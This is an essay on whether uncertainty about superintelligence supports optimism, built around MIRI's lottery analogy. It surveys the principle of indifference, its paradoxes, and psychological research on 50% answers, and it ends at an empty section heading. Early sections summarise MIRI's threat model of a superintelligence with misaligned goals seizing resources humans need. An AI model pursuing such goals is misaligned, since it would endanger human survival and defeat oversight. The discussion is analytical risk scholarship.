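# Does not knowing the future justify expecting it to go well? The lottery argument

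## The lottery comparison and what it is meant to show

*The Problem* (2025) is an essay on the danger of building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all mental abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades on the technical side of AI risk, published it in February and reposted it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 August. Rob Bensinger was the main author. Late in the essay, he and his colleagues address a thought many readers will have had: nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, so perhaps there is no reason to expect it to do anything terrible.

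They answer that this ignorance is no ground for optimism. They call it a fallacy to infer that good and bad outcomes are equally likely because we cannot foresee the details. They compare this to concluding that you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. They also claim that "most of the 'lottery tickets' humanity could draw will be losing numbers". That is a factual claim about the possible futures, separate from the logical point about what follows from ignorance, and a reader can accept either without the other.

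The claim of fact depends on the rest of the essay, which has five steps. First, MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers have advantages in speed and memory that will remain after they match the best scientists. Second, a superintelligence will pursue its goals tenaciously, because long and complicated tasks require tenacity. Third, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, because engineers grow modern AI systems through automatic training instead of designing them, and MIRI holds that training shapes a system's behavior without determining its goals. Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take the resources people need to live, because more matter, more energy and fewer rivals help with almost any goal. Fifth, governments could prevent this by halting progress toward superintelligence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance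 of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) already contained the argument's premise that most goals would set an AI against human interests. The essay's estimate of the chance of extinction is contested, even among people who share the worry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy put the chance of AI takeover, which is not quite the same event as extinction, at about 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* (2025), agreed with the thesis provided that "probably" was added before "dies". A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the thesis unproven, writing that it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with other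 goals would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the lottery in the book too. In a passage that Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that nobody knows how a buyer will pick her numbers or which numbers will come up, yet all this uncertainty "adds up to a very strong prediction" that she will not win. Their other example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can trace the molecules. They call such forecasts "easy calls", and they count the outcome of building superintelligence among them, though not its date or details. Quirk likes the passage but objects that the physics example hints at a confidence close to that of a natural law. The objection is fair, because people are confident about ice and lotteries as a result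 of already understanding how both work. Uncertainty about the details doesn't weaken that confidence, but it doesn't produce it either.

### What a lottery player knows

Take a lottery in which the player marks six numbers from 1 to 49 and the operator draws six. The number of different combinations is

(49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816,

and one of them is hers. A person's *credence* in a claim is how strongly she believes it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The player's credence that she will win the jackpot should be about 0.00000007, and her credence that she will lose about 0.99999993. She can be this sure while knowing nothing at all about which numbers will come up. If someone asked her to name the winning combination, she would have no reason to prefer any of the fourteen million to any other. To bring her chance of winning up to the 50%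 of the fallacy she would have to buy 6,991,908 different tickets.

Explaining the fallacy requires two more terms. A *partition* divides everything that could happen into outcomes of which exactly one will occur. "Win" and "lose" form a partition of the draw, and so does the list of all 13,983,816 combinations. A *weighting* gives each outcome in a partition a share of the probability. The shares must add up to 1, but they need not be equal. In a fair lottery, equal shares are correct for the full list of combinations. Adding up the shares of the 13,983,815 losing combinations then gives the correct weighting for "win" and "lose", which is 1 in 13,983,816 for "win" and the rest for "lose". The man who says 50% has therefore chosen a valid partition but given its outcomes the wrong weights.

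LessWrong's wiki explains the mistake differently in its entry on "antipredictions" (statements that sound bold although they stay close to an even spread of probability). It says the error is to treat winning as one of two possibilities when it is one of millions. This is sound advice for lottery players, but only because the combinations in a lottery are equally likely, which the items on a long list often are not. A critic of MIRI gives a good example in *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025). He is about to meet a stranger and wonders how many children the stranger has. The argument goes that the answer is surely a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and more than 99.9% of such numbers are greater than a million, so the stranger almost certainly has more than a million children. The count is right, but it is absurd to treat all those numbers as equally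 likely.

So the lottery player is entitled to equal weights because of what is known about the machine. The operator mixes identical balls and draws them blind, and statisticians have checked the results. Krawczyk, Rachubik and Kachurka report in *Who are we?*, a page on a University of Warsaw website about lotteries, that the large majority of studies found no bias, including a 1997 analysis of the British national lottery and a 2010 analysis of a Californian one. With such a machine, a player can work out the odds by counting. If the operator draws a number between 000 and 999, the chance that it is below 700 is seven in ten, because seven in ten of the numbers are below 700. If one ball turned out to be heavier than the rest, the partition and the count would stay the same, but the weights given to the numbers would have to change.

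The player's odds can also be estimated from the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in past cases judged similar. Over enough years, jackpot wins divided by tickets sold should be close to the calculated one in fourteen million. Base rates are easy to misjudge by feel. Krawczyk and colleagues observe that newspapers photograph the winners, while almost nobody documents the billions of losing tickets. A base rate for superintelligence is harder to estimate because there are no past cases to count. Anyone who wants one has to decide first which other events are similar enough, and people disagree about that.

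A player's credence can change during the draw, and the arithmetic here bears on a hope that often comes up in discussions of AI, that some surprise will improve matters. In an exchange reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky grants that another surprising revolution in the field may well come before human-level AI. To expect one that brings particular miraculous benefits, he says, is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball comes up 37. Suppose that it does. If 37 is on the player's ticket, her chance rises to 1 in 1,712,304. If it is not, her chance is zero. Before the draw, the first ball has a 6 in 49 chance of being one of hers and a 43 in 49 chance of being one of the others, and

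(6/49) × (1/1,712,304) + (43/49) × 0 = 1/13,983,816,

which is exactly where she started. Knowing that a surprise is coming adds nothing to her prospects unless she has some reason to think it will favour her. The same arithmetic binds a pessimist who counts on unnamed surprises to make things worse.

### Three arguments that use the comparison

At least three different arguments about superintelligence draw on the lottery. None of them has a standard name, and "even-odds", "single-scenario" and "losing-tickets" are only descriptive labels. The **even-odds argument** is the one that MIRI calls a fallacy:

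1. Superintelligence will either go well for humanity or go badly.
2. Nobody has evidence that favours one of these outcomes over the other.
3. Outcomes should get equal probability when no evidence favours one over another.
4. Therefore the chance of each is 50%.

Step 3 is the principle of indifference, a rule that philosophers of probability still dispute. In the lottery, the argument fails earlier, at step 2, because the player has excellent evidence that she will lose. The comparison therefore refutes anyone who arrives at 50% only because there are two outcomes. Someone who claims to have no evidence either way about superintelligence is in a different position from the lottery player and needs a separate answer.

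The **single-scenario argument** starts from a much longer list of futures:

1. The future could unfold in a very large number of ways.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI is one of them.
3. No evidence singles it out from the rest.
4. Therefore a catastrophe caused by AI is improbable.

The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander has attacked him for it. In this argument, catastrophe is like a winning lottery ticket. It could come up, as any combination could, but it would be strange to plan one's life around it. People who worry about AI have used the same pattern for their own purposes. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an older LessWrong post, applies it to how fast an AI might improve itself. On a scale from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe, the range from a week to a century is narrow, and no more special than the numbers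 on one lottery ticket. On this reasoning, an AI's runaway self-improvement would probably take less than a week or more than a century. The post describes this version of the reasoning as naive.

The **losing-tickets argument** uses a long list as well, and comes out on the other side:

1. Nobody can predict which goals a superintelligence will have, or what state of the world it will try to bring about.
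2. Most of the possible goals, and most of the possible states of the world, are incompatible with human survival.
3. Whatever settles the matter does not favour the few that are compatible with it.
4. Therefore humanity should expect a bad outcome.

The first two steps stay close to MIRI's wording, and the second rests on the idea that most goals give an AI a reason to take resources from people. Step 3 does not appear in the lottery passage, but the argument fails without it. A large number of bad possibilities does not by itself make a bad outcome likely, just as the many numbers above a million did not make it likely that the stranger had more than a million children. Earlier in the essay, MIRI defends something like step 3 by arguing that developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into an AI. That claim is about how training works, so the lottery comparison cannot confirm it.

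People use the even-odds and single-scenario arguments to support optimism and the losing-tickets argument to support pessimism, although a 50% chance of disaster looks optimistic mainly in comparison with MIRI's 90%. The two optimistic arguments are inconsistent, because catastrophe cannot both have a 50% chance and be improbable. The single-scenario and losing-tickets arguments are both *counting arguments*, in which people estimate how likely a kind of outcome is from how many possibilities of that kind there are. The rare ticket is catastrophe in the single-scenario argument and survival in the losing-tickets argument.

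Refuting one of the three does not establish another. A woman who holds nine of the ten tickets in a raffle has a 90% chance of winning. If she says her chance is 50% because she will either win or lose, she commits the same fallacy as the lottery player. Exposing the fallacy shows that she has given no good reason for her number, but not whether the number is too high or too low. So MIRI can be right about the even-odds argument, and the chance of extinction could still be 2% or 95%. Similarly, a critic who finds a flaw in the losing-tickets argument has removed one reason to expect disaster, but would need further reasons to expect survival.

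In the raffle and the lottery, those further reasons are easy to get. Anyone can count the tickets, find out how the organiser draws them, and work out the right weighting from that. Nobody has watched a series of superintelligences arrive, and no rulebook lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Anyone who gives an estimate, hopeful or grim, of how superintelligence will turn out therefore has to say what we know about the future that could justify their weighting, as knowledge of the drawing machine does for a lottery.

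## Whether ignorance makes winning and losing equally likely

The lottery comparison does not refute someone who claims to have no evidence about superintelligence. But to reach 50%, that person has to rely on step 3 of the even-odds argument, the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favors one over another.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace built his definition of probability on this idea. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, he divides the number of favourable cases by the number of all possible cases. The cases have to be "equally possible", by which he means that we are "equally undecided" about them. He later concedes that it is "one of the most delicate points" of the theory to judge how possible each case is. He gives the example of a coin thrown twice. Three of the four equally possible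 results contain at least one head, so the chance of at least one head is 3/4. But a beginner who listed the results as no heads, one head and two heads, and was equally undecided about those three, would get 2/3.

A person who had never heard how lotteries work would also have to choose between listing two outcomes, winning and losing, and listing all 13,983,816 combinations. The principle as Laplace worded it allows either list, so it allows the chance of winning to be either 1/2 or 1 in 13,983,816. The second answer is right because swapping the numbers painted on any two balls would not change how the draw works. Such swaps can turn the player's combination into any other, so all combinations are equally likely. They cannot turn the one winning combination into the whole set of losing ones, so they give no reason to think winning and losing equally likely.

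John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the principle went wrong by dropping such facts. In *Problems for Probability*, he writes that the early theorists studied games designed to make the outcomes equally likely. Their successors kept the idea that there was "no reason to favor one over the other" but ignored the game designs that had justified it. He asks the reader to imagine two coins lying in a display, with no account of how they got there. The odds for tossed coins don't apply. If a collector laid them out to show both faces, one head and one tail is almost certain.

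### Keynes's restriction

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name and then attacked it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he considers a book whose colour he has no evidence about. If ignorance made "this book is red" as likely as not, it would do the same for "this book is black" and "this book is blue". At most one of the three can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 3/2. In another example, someone who knows nothing about the size of countries asks where a man lives. If Great Britain and Ireland are each as likely as France, the British Isles are twice as likely as France. But the person could equally have started by comparing the British Isles with France and called those two equally likely.

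Keynes saw that these cases all went wrong in the same way, because one of the alternatives combined several of the same kind. "Not red" contains black, blue and every other colour, and "the British Isles" contains two of the places on the list. He therefore ruled out equal probabilities whenever we know that one of the alternatives splits into two that are possible, incompatible and of the same form as the original pair. Combinations in a lottery pass this test, since none of them contains another. Keynes says outright that a statement and its denial fail it, so his rule doesn't allow equal probabilities for "I will win" and "I will not win", or for "superintelligence will go well" and "it will not".

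He added that any evidence bearing on one alternative must be matched by corresponding evidence bearing on the other. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls. If they draw by hand, colour makes no difference to which ball comes out, and we can ignore it. If they draw with a magnet, and the black balls are iron while the white ones are tin, the difference between the balls matters a great deal. We can say that nothing favours either colour only if we have already judged that the known differences between the balls are irrelevant. Step 2 of the even-odds argument takes this judgement for granted, but we can't make it from ignorance.

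### The cube factory and the random chord

Restricting the principle to alternatives that cannot be split doesn't help when every alternative can be split. In a much-discussed example from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. Suppose the sides are between 0 and 1 foot long. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

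- If all side lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because half the range lies below half a foot.
- If all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The volumes run from 0 to 1 cubic foot, and a cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The question concerns the same cubes both times, and the person asking knows nothing about lengths that she doesn't also know about volumes. If she spread her probability evenly over the area of a face, her answer would be 1/4. In general, spreading it evenly over the side length raised to the power *k* gives (1/2)^*k*, so she can get any number between 0 and 1 by choosing *k*. The philosopher Schwarz writes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle gives equal probability to propositions that are similar in some respect, and that the tricky part is to say which respect counts.

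Some mathematicians see no problem here. In a 2018 Physics Stack Exchange discussion, *significance of cube factory paradox*, one of them objected that a quantity and its square generally have different distributions, and asked who would expect otherwise. He is right about the mathematics. The paradox is a problem only for someone who thinks that ignorance alone determines the correct distribution.

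An older puzzle raises the same problem. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely, the answer is 1/3. If the chord crosses a given radius at right angles and every crossing point is equally likely, it is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4. Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed.

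Norton shows that indifference can give contradictory probabilities even when the list of outcomes is finite. His board has thirteen squares in the shape of a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 and columns to match. Somebody has picked one square by an unknown method. Indifference between the five rows gives each row a probability of 1/5, so the single squares at the top and bottom each get 1/5. Both lie in the middle column, whose probability is therefore at least 2/5. But indifference between the five columns makes it 1/5. The board looks the same when turned on its side, so there is no reason to prefer rows to columns. One could instead assign equal probabilities to the thirteen squares, but an unknown method of picking doesn't guarantee that they are equally likely either.

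### Three attempts at repair

Keynes thought he could rescue many of the continuous cases by cutting a line into equal segments before applying the principle. Each segment is then an alternative that doesn't contain another segment of the same length. In *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey agreed that the segments satisfy Keynes's conditions, but objected that an analogous case satisfies them too. The cubes show why this objection defeats Keynes's method. The method gives 1/2 again if we cut the side lengths into a thousand equal segments, but 1/8 if we cut the volumes that way instead.

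The American physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so restating a problem without adding information must not change the answer. Bertrand's puzzle does not say exactly where the circle is. If someone throws long straws onto a floor from far away, a circle drawn slightly further to the left should catch long and short chords in the same proportions as before. Of Bertrand's three methods, only the one that gives 1/2 has this property. Critics usually object that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand asked, because throwing straws is only one way of producing chords. Spinning a pointer fixed to the edge of the circle is another, and it gives 1/3.

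Jaynes's method also resolves the conflict over the cubes, but only if their size has a lower limit above zero. If the answer must not depend on the unit of length, ranges whose ends have the same ratio should get equal probability, so a side between 1/4 and 1/2 is as likely as one between 1/2 and 1. If a factory's cubes have sides from 1/4 to 1, the chance of a side of at most 1/2 is therefore 1/2. Volume gives the same answer, because the volumes run from 1/64 to 1 and a cube with side 1/2 has a volume of 1/8, which is eight times 1/64 and an eighth of 1. But van Fraassen's cubes can be as small as you like. There are endlessly many ranges below 1/4, each half as long as the one before, and all of them would need the same probability. Adding the same number endlessly never gives 1, so this distribution doesn't exist for his factory.

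In 2009, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposed repairing the principle by applying it only to the quantities that explain the others. If the factory saws bars into lengths, the length of the cut explains the volume, and the answer is 1/2. If it casts each cube from a measured amount of molten metal, the amount of metal explains the length, and the answer is 1/8. This seems the most sensible of the repairs, since it relies on how the outcome comes about, which also decided the matter in the lottery. But it requires knowing how the factory works, and the principle was supposed to help people who don't. Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help them either, because the result depends on how many kinds of factory somebody has thought of. Equal shares for sawing and casting give (1/2 + 1/8) ÷ 2 = 5/16, but adding a third kind of factory, one that sets the area of a face, lowers the average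 to 7/24.

### Giving up the single number

Other philosophers conclude that no numerical probability can represent ignorance. The logician Boole held this view in the nineteenth century, before the modern debate began. Keynes quotes him in a footnote as saying that the right expression for entire ignorance is the indefinite form 0/0, not 1/2.

Norton splits the principle of indifference into two claims. The first is that people without a reason to prefer one possibility to another should not prefer it, which he regards as a truism. The second is that they should express this by giving the possibilities equal *probabilities*, which he rejects. He argues that total ignorance gives the same neutral value to every outcome that might or might not happen. With the two displayed coins, "exactly one head" gets the same value as "head on the first coin, tail on the second", although it also covers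 a tail on the first and a head on the second. Probabilities cannot work this way, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. So he concludes that complete ignorance is not a state of probability. Norton also mentions a variant by the philosopher Ben Eva, in which one refuses to compare the incompatible outcomes at all.

Both versions are a problem when people have to act. Suppose insurance against a £100 loss costs £10. Someone who cares only about the average result should buy it if the probability of the loss is above 10%, and not if it is below. If the loss, its absence and any part of either all have the same neutral value, she can't tell whether to buy it.

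*Imprecise credences* are a middle option, in which a person has a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%, instead of a single number, and doesn't rule out any number in the range. If the same action is best for every number in the range, she takes it. She will accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence goes well and costs a cent if it doesn't, because any probability above roughly one in a hundred billion makes the bet worth taking. Accepting it shows only that her whole range lies above that threshold. It doesn't support the argument, sometimes made using such bets, that everyone must have an exact credence deep down.

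Using a range of probabilities causes difficulty when different numbers in the range favor different choices. The philosopher Adam Elga considered two bets on the same claim, one offered right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens. But for a person whose range is 10% to 80%, the first bet is worth $12.50 at 10% and −$5 at 80%, and the second is worth −$7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. If she may turn down any bet that has a negative expected value at some probability in her range, she may turn down both and miss a certain $5. Defenders of ranges answer that she should plan for the two bets together, which secures the $5 but requires a more complicated rule for choosing.

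Very wide ranges can also prevent someone from learning from evidence. Suppose she starts with the full range from 0 to 100%, then finds evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Every credence strictly between the ends rises, for example from 50% to 67% and from 10% to 18%, but together they still fill the range from 0 to 100%. For the evidence to change her range, she must start with a narrower one, and she then has to explain why she chose it.

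There is no consensus on whether the principle of indifference is valid. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space*, a paper in a philosophy of science archive, argues that the principle's validity "remains undecided" because nobody has proved whether a consistent mathematical version of it exists. Even if one does, the even-odds argument works only if that version applies to "well or badly" and gives each outcome a probability of one half.

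### Fifty-fifty at the Large Hadron Collider

On 30 April 2009 the American satirical news programme *The Daily Show* broadcast a segment about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. John Oliver interviewed Walter Wagner, a science teacher who had sued in a federal court in Honolulu to stop the collider from starting up. Wagner put the chance that it would destroy the world at one in two. He reasoned that a thing will either happen or not, "and so the best guess is 1 in 2" (Schneier 2009, *Mathematical Illiteracy*). Oliver said he wasn't sure that was how probability works. Banks (2009), in the *Physics World* blog post *The Daily Show does CERN*, gives nearly the same quotation but ends it with "1 or 2", apparently a slip, since Banks also reports the estimate as one in two.

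This is the even-odds argument almost word for word, but it comes from an edited comedy segment and may not fairly represent Wagner's full case. *Comedy news show takes on the LHC* (2009), an article in ATLAS e-News, a newsletter of one of the collider's experiments, reports that the programme deliberately intercut his remarks with contrasting ones from the CERN physicist John Ellis, who said there was a "zero percent chance" of danger.

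The physicist Ted Bunn sees some merit in the remark. In *The Daily Show on probability theory*, he explains that many statisticians start from the probabilities that assume the least, and that by one standard measure, entropy, 50-50 assumes the least about two possible outcomes. But the measure doesn't determine which two outcomes to start with. If we split "the collider destroys the world" into "by means of a black hole" and "in some other way", and leave "it does not" whole, the probabilities that assume the least are 1/3 each. The probability of destruction rises to 2/3 without any new physics. If we split the safe outcome instead, that probability falls to 1/3.

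Bunn's own, simpler objection is that neither Wagner nor anybody else was ignorant. Cosmic rays constantly hit the atmosphere at energies similar to the collider's, and the Earth is still here. With that and other background knowledge, Bunn puts the probability of destruction at essentially zero. Wagner himself used background knowledge when it suited him. At the end of the segment, as transcribed by a reader of Schneier's blog, he says there is a zero percent chance that breeding would work if he and Oliver were the last two people alive. Oliver had proposed that they try it because the odds were 50-50 by Wagner's logic.

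Some of Schneier's other readers came to Wagner's defence. If we really know nothing, they wrote, 50-50 is as good a guess as any. One of them added that a guess based on absolute ignorance is useless for deciding what to do, except as a sign that we urgently need to learn more. Another replied that two possibilities with unknown probabilities are a different thing from two possibilities with equal ones. (People do often say "50%" when they mean only that they don't know.)

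### Fifty per cent as a starting point for AI

Collisions similar to the collider's have happened many times in nature, but nothing comparable has happened with superintelligence, so the even-odds argument deserves more serious consideration here than it got when Wagner made it. Its best defence is that superintelligence has no equivalent of the lottery's list of combinations, which a critic can point to and explain why it is the right list. Without such a list, the defence goes, other ways of dividing up the outcomes are no less arbitrary than "well or badly".

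Suppose he counts survivors instead. There are about eight billion people, so if every number of survivors from zero to eight billion is equally likely, the chance of extinction is one in eight billion. If he gives each person a separate 50% chance of survival, the chance that everyone dies is a half multiplied by itself eight billion times, which is a decimal point followed by some 2.4 billion zeros. Or he could list six ways for things to go badly and two for them to go well, and conclude that disaster has a 75% chance. Anyone who spreads equal probability over the goals an AI might have faces the same problem, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "well" and "badly" has some merit, since it marks the distinction people care about and the answer does not change when somebody thinks of a seventh way for things to go badly.

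Another argument for 50% is that a forecaster who knows nothing should say it to limit the worst case. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs but 0.81 if it doesn't, and any forecast other than 50% risks a score above 0.25.

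For the defence to work, "well" and "badly" must first have agreed boundaries. If everyone survived in comfort but AI systems permanently made all the important decisions, some people would say the future had gone well and others would call it a catastrophe. Unless such a future is impossible, moving it from "well" to "badly" should change the probability of each, but the even-odds argument gives 50% either way. The argument from caution, which picks the forecast with the smallest worst-case penalty, has the same weakness, because it would give each outcome a third if three were listed.

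The defence also requires the evidence to balance, and hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks it does. MIRI's five steps are reasons to expect a bad outcome. One reason to expect a good outcome is that the companies building AI want their systems to do what people ask, whereas nobody steers the balls in a fair lottery. One can find either reason weak, but they differ in kind, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they cancelled exactly. They also do not meet Keynes's requirement that the evidence on each side have the same form.

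If every partition is equally arbitrary, a person who has read nothing about AI has exactly as much reason to accept the 50% from "well or badly" as the one in eight billion or 75% from other partitions. She can adopt 50% as a conventional starting point, but she should expect to move away from it quickly once she looks at the evidence. A single finding that is four times as likely if superintelligence goes badly would raise her probability of a bad outcome from 50% to 80%, and one that is four times as likely if it goes well would lower it to 20%.

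The 50% figure doesn't support expecting things to go well, because the same reasoning that gives success a 50% chance also gives disaster a 50% chance. That is a high chance of disaster. One of Schneier's commenters asked readers to imagine telling a man in the street that you will flip a coin and shoot him if it lands tails. Nobody would expect him to be calmed by knowing that heads is just as likely.

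## How people assign chances when they do not know

Walter Wagner explained how he got one in two, so he evidently meant it as a probability. Most people who say "fifty-fifty" don't explain it, and some don't mean a number at all. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when several surveys asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and suspiciously many people answered exactly 50.

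In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced the excess of 50% answers to the open-ended format, in which respondents had to supply their own number. Some people who had no idea thought "fifty-fifty" and answered 50. When the researchers offered a scale that showed the possible answers, the excess vanished. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. People explained 50% as "don't know" more often than they did other answers. The estimates they explained this way were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, so these people seem to have been right that they did not know.

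A much larger experiment tested how the response format changes the answers. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 5,366 members of a Dutch survey panel up to 18 questions about death, flu and heart disease. A third typed a number, a third clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and the rest clicked on a line and then adjusted their answer under a magnifier. With the plain line, the share of answers at exactly 50% was 10 percentage points lower than with typing. Part of that drop is spurious, because the line recorded two decimals and a click aimed at 50 could register as 50.23. With all answers rounded to whole numbers, the drop was 4 points. The average probabilities didn't differ systematically between the formats.

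However, people who have no opinion still have none when they answer by clicking on a line. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues compared the two formats in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (2002). They concluded that the excess 50s express uncertainty about what to answer, and that people who would otherwise say 50 are likely to click anywhere on the line. A click at 30 or 80 from someone with no idea is harder to spot than a 50. Teaching people about the risk may help more. Lipkus and co-workers at Duke University analysed the answers of 316 men, aged 40 to 70, before and after a lesson on prostate cancer. After the lesson, the men answered "50%" less often and judged the risks more accurately.

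Someone who answers 50% when a pollster asks about AI catastrophe may therefore have no view on it. Counting her as alarmed would be a mistake, and so would treating her answer like that of a researcher who reached 50% by working through the arguments. Asking her what she meant would help to tell the two apart.

### Equal shares of whatever the question suggests

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested whether rewording a question can change how people divide them. They asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two cases (it will be or it won't). They asked others the equivalent question of how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests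 seven.

In the experiment, 94 people answered this question and two others like it. When the wording suggested a longer list, 49% of the answers matched an equal split across that list, such as one in seven for the days of the week, compared with only 19% when the wording suggested two cases.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the original experiments online with 603 Americans. Half saw the two-case wording of every question, and half saw the other wording.

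| Event | Equal share, two cases | Median answer | Equal share, longer list | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a scoring title contested by seven teams | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 stocks | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| K.T., one of 100 applicants for 10 jobs, gets an offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

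The medians moved in the predicted direction on every question, although the difference between the two groups on the IBM question could easily be due to chance. On the weekday question, the longer-list wording had the higher equal share and drew higher answers, which rules out the explanation that this wording simply makes people give lower numbers. The effect also doesn't require complete ignorance. In the K.T. question, participants knew how many applicants would get a job and had read part of a letter describing K.T. as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways.

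Even when the wording suggested two cases, only 19% of participants gave Sunday a chance of about 50%, while 34% gave it about one in seven, apparently because they counted the days of the week.

The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and one disappeared. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered 144 people a choice between $10 for sure and $50 if a particular stock rose more than any other that day. The bet was taken by 23% of people given the two-case wording and 11% of those given the other. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference well within chance. Ding and Feldman call their replication "mostly successful" because three of the four experiments worked. But in one experiment one of three questions failed, and they decided how to count that experiment only after seeing the data. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists the result as "mixed".

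The bet result did not replicate, so it is unclear whether the wording affects what people do as well as what they say. The replication paid everyone the same whatever they chose, whereas some participants in the original study received what they had picked. *Partition-Dependent Framing Effects in Lab and Field Prediction Markets*, by Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, reports the effect among informed traders with money at stake, including people betting on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup.

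Professional forecasting has the same difficulty. Decision analysts often list possible outcomes and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that these probabilities are biased towards being equal for every outcome listed, even when the people giving them are trained in decision analysis. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the bias remains when people answer with a range instead of a single number.

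A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter for an estimate of AI risk. Suppose that every answer is a mixture of the equal share and the person's own view. For the Sunday question, the equal shares under the two wordings are 36 points apart, and the average answers in the replication (32% and 27%) were about 5 points apart. The equal share would then make up about 15% of each answer. Someone whose own view is that AI catastrophe has a 5% chance, and who hears a question that suggests two cases, would answer

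0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 5% ≈ 12%.

Someone whose own view is 90% would answer 84%. If the question listed catastrophe as one of ten possible futures, the same two people would answer about 6% and 78%. So a two-case question overstates mild worry and understates strong worry, while a long list produces lower answers from both people than the two-case question does. The 15% is only an example, since the same calculation gives 4% for the IBM question and 47% for the weekday one.

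### Whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

People who expect AI to go well can be accused of wishful thinking, which means judging an outcome more probable because they want it. Psychologists have found this effect surprisingly hard to demonstrate. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), Krizan and Windschitl distinguish wishful thinking from overoptimism with other causes, such as never having read about a danger. To isolate the effect of desire, they pooled experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. They concluded that the evidence for wishful thinking was limited, even though the idea is popular. They also discuss the possibility that desire sometimes makes people less optimistic.

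In a later review, *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl report that desire affects yes-or-no predictions differently from judgements of probability. One explanation is "biased guessing", and *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported it with five experiments. A woman who will win £10 if a fair coin lands heads may well predict heads, because she has to say something and heads is what she wants. If she has to give a probability instead, she can still say 50%. On this account, a bare prediction that AI will turn out fine is more suspect than a stated probability of 10% for disaster.

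Evidence that people overestimate the chances of what they want is stronger outside the laboratory. Massey and colleagues (2011) followed sports fans who predicted results through a season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. The fans were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers compared fans with different loyalties and teams with different opponents, and concluded that the fans were overoptimistic because they wanted their teams to win. They suggest that experience can help people tell likely wins from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, because new information also gives them new ways to justify the prediction they prefer.

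Neither kind of study matches the situation of someone forecasting superintelligence. The fans found out every week whether they had been right, but no forecaster of human extinction will get that kind of feedback. Participants in the pooled experiments couldn't influence the outcomes, whereas the head of an AI company can influence how AI turns out and may profit from it. It is reasonable to scrutinize the estimates of people with a stake in the answer more closely, but these studies don't show how much to raise or lower them.

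### Percentages and "1 in X"

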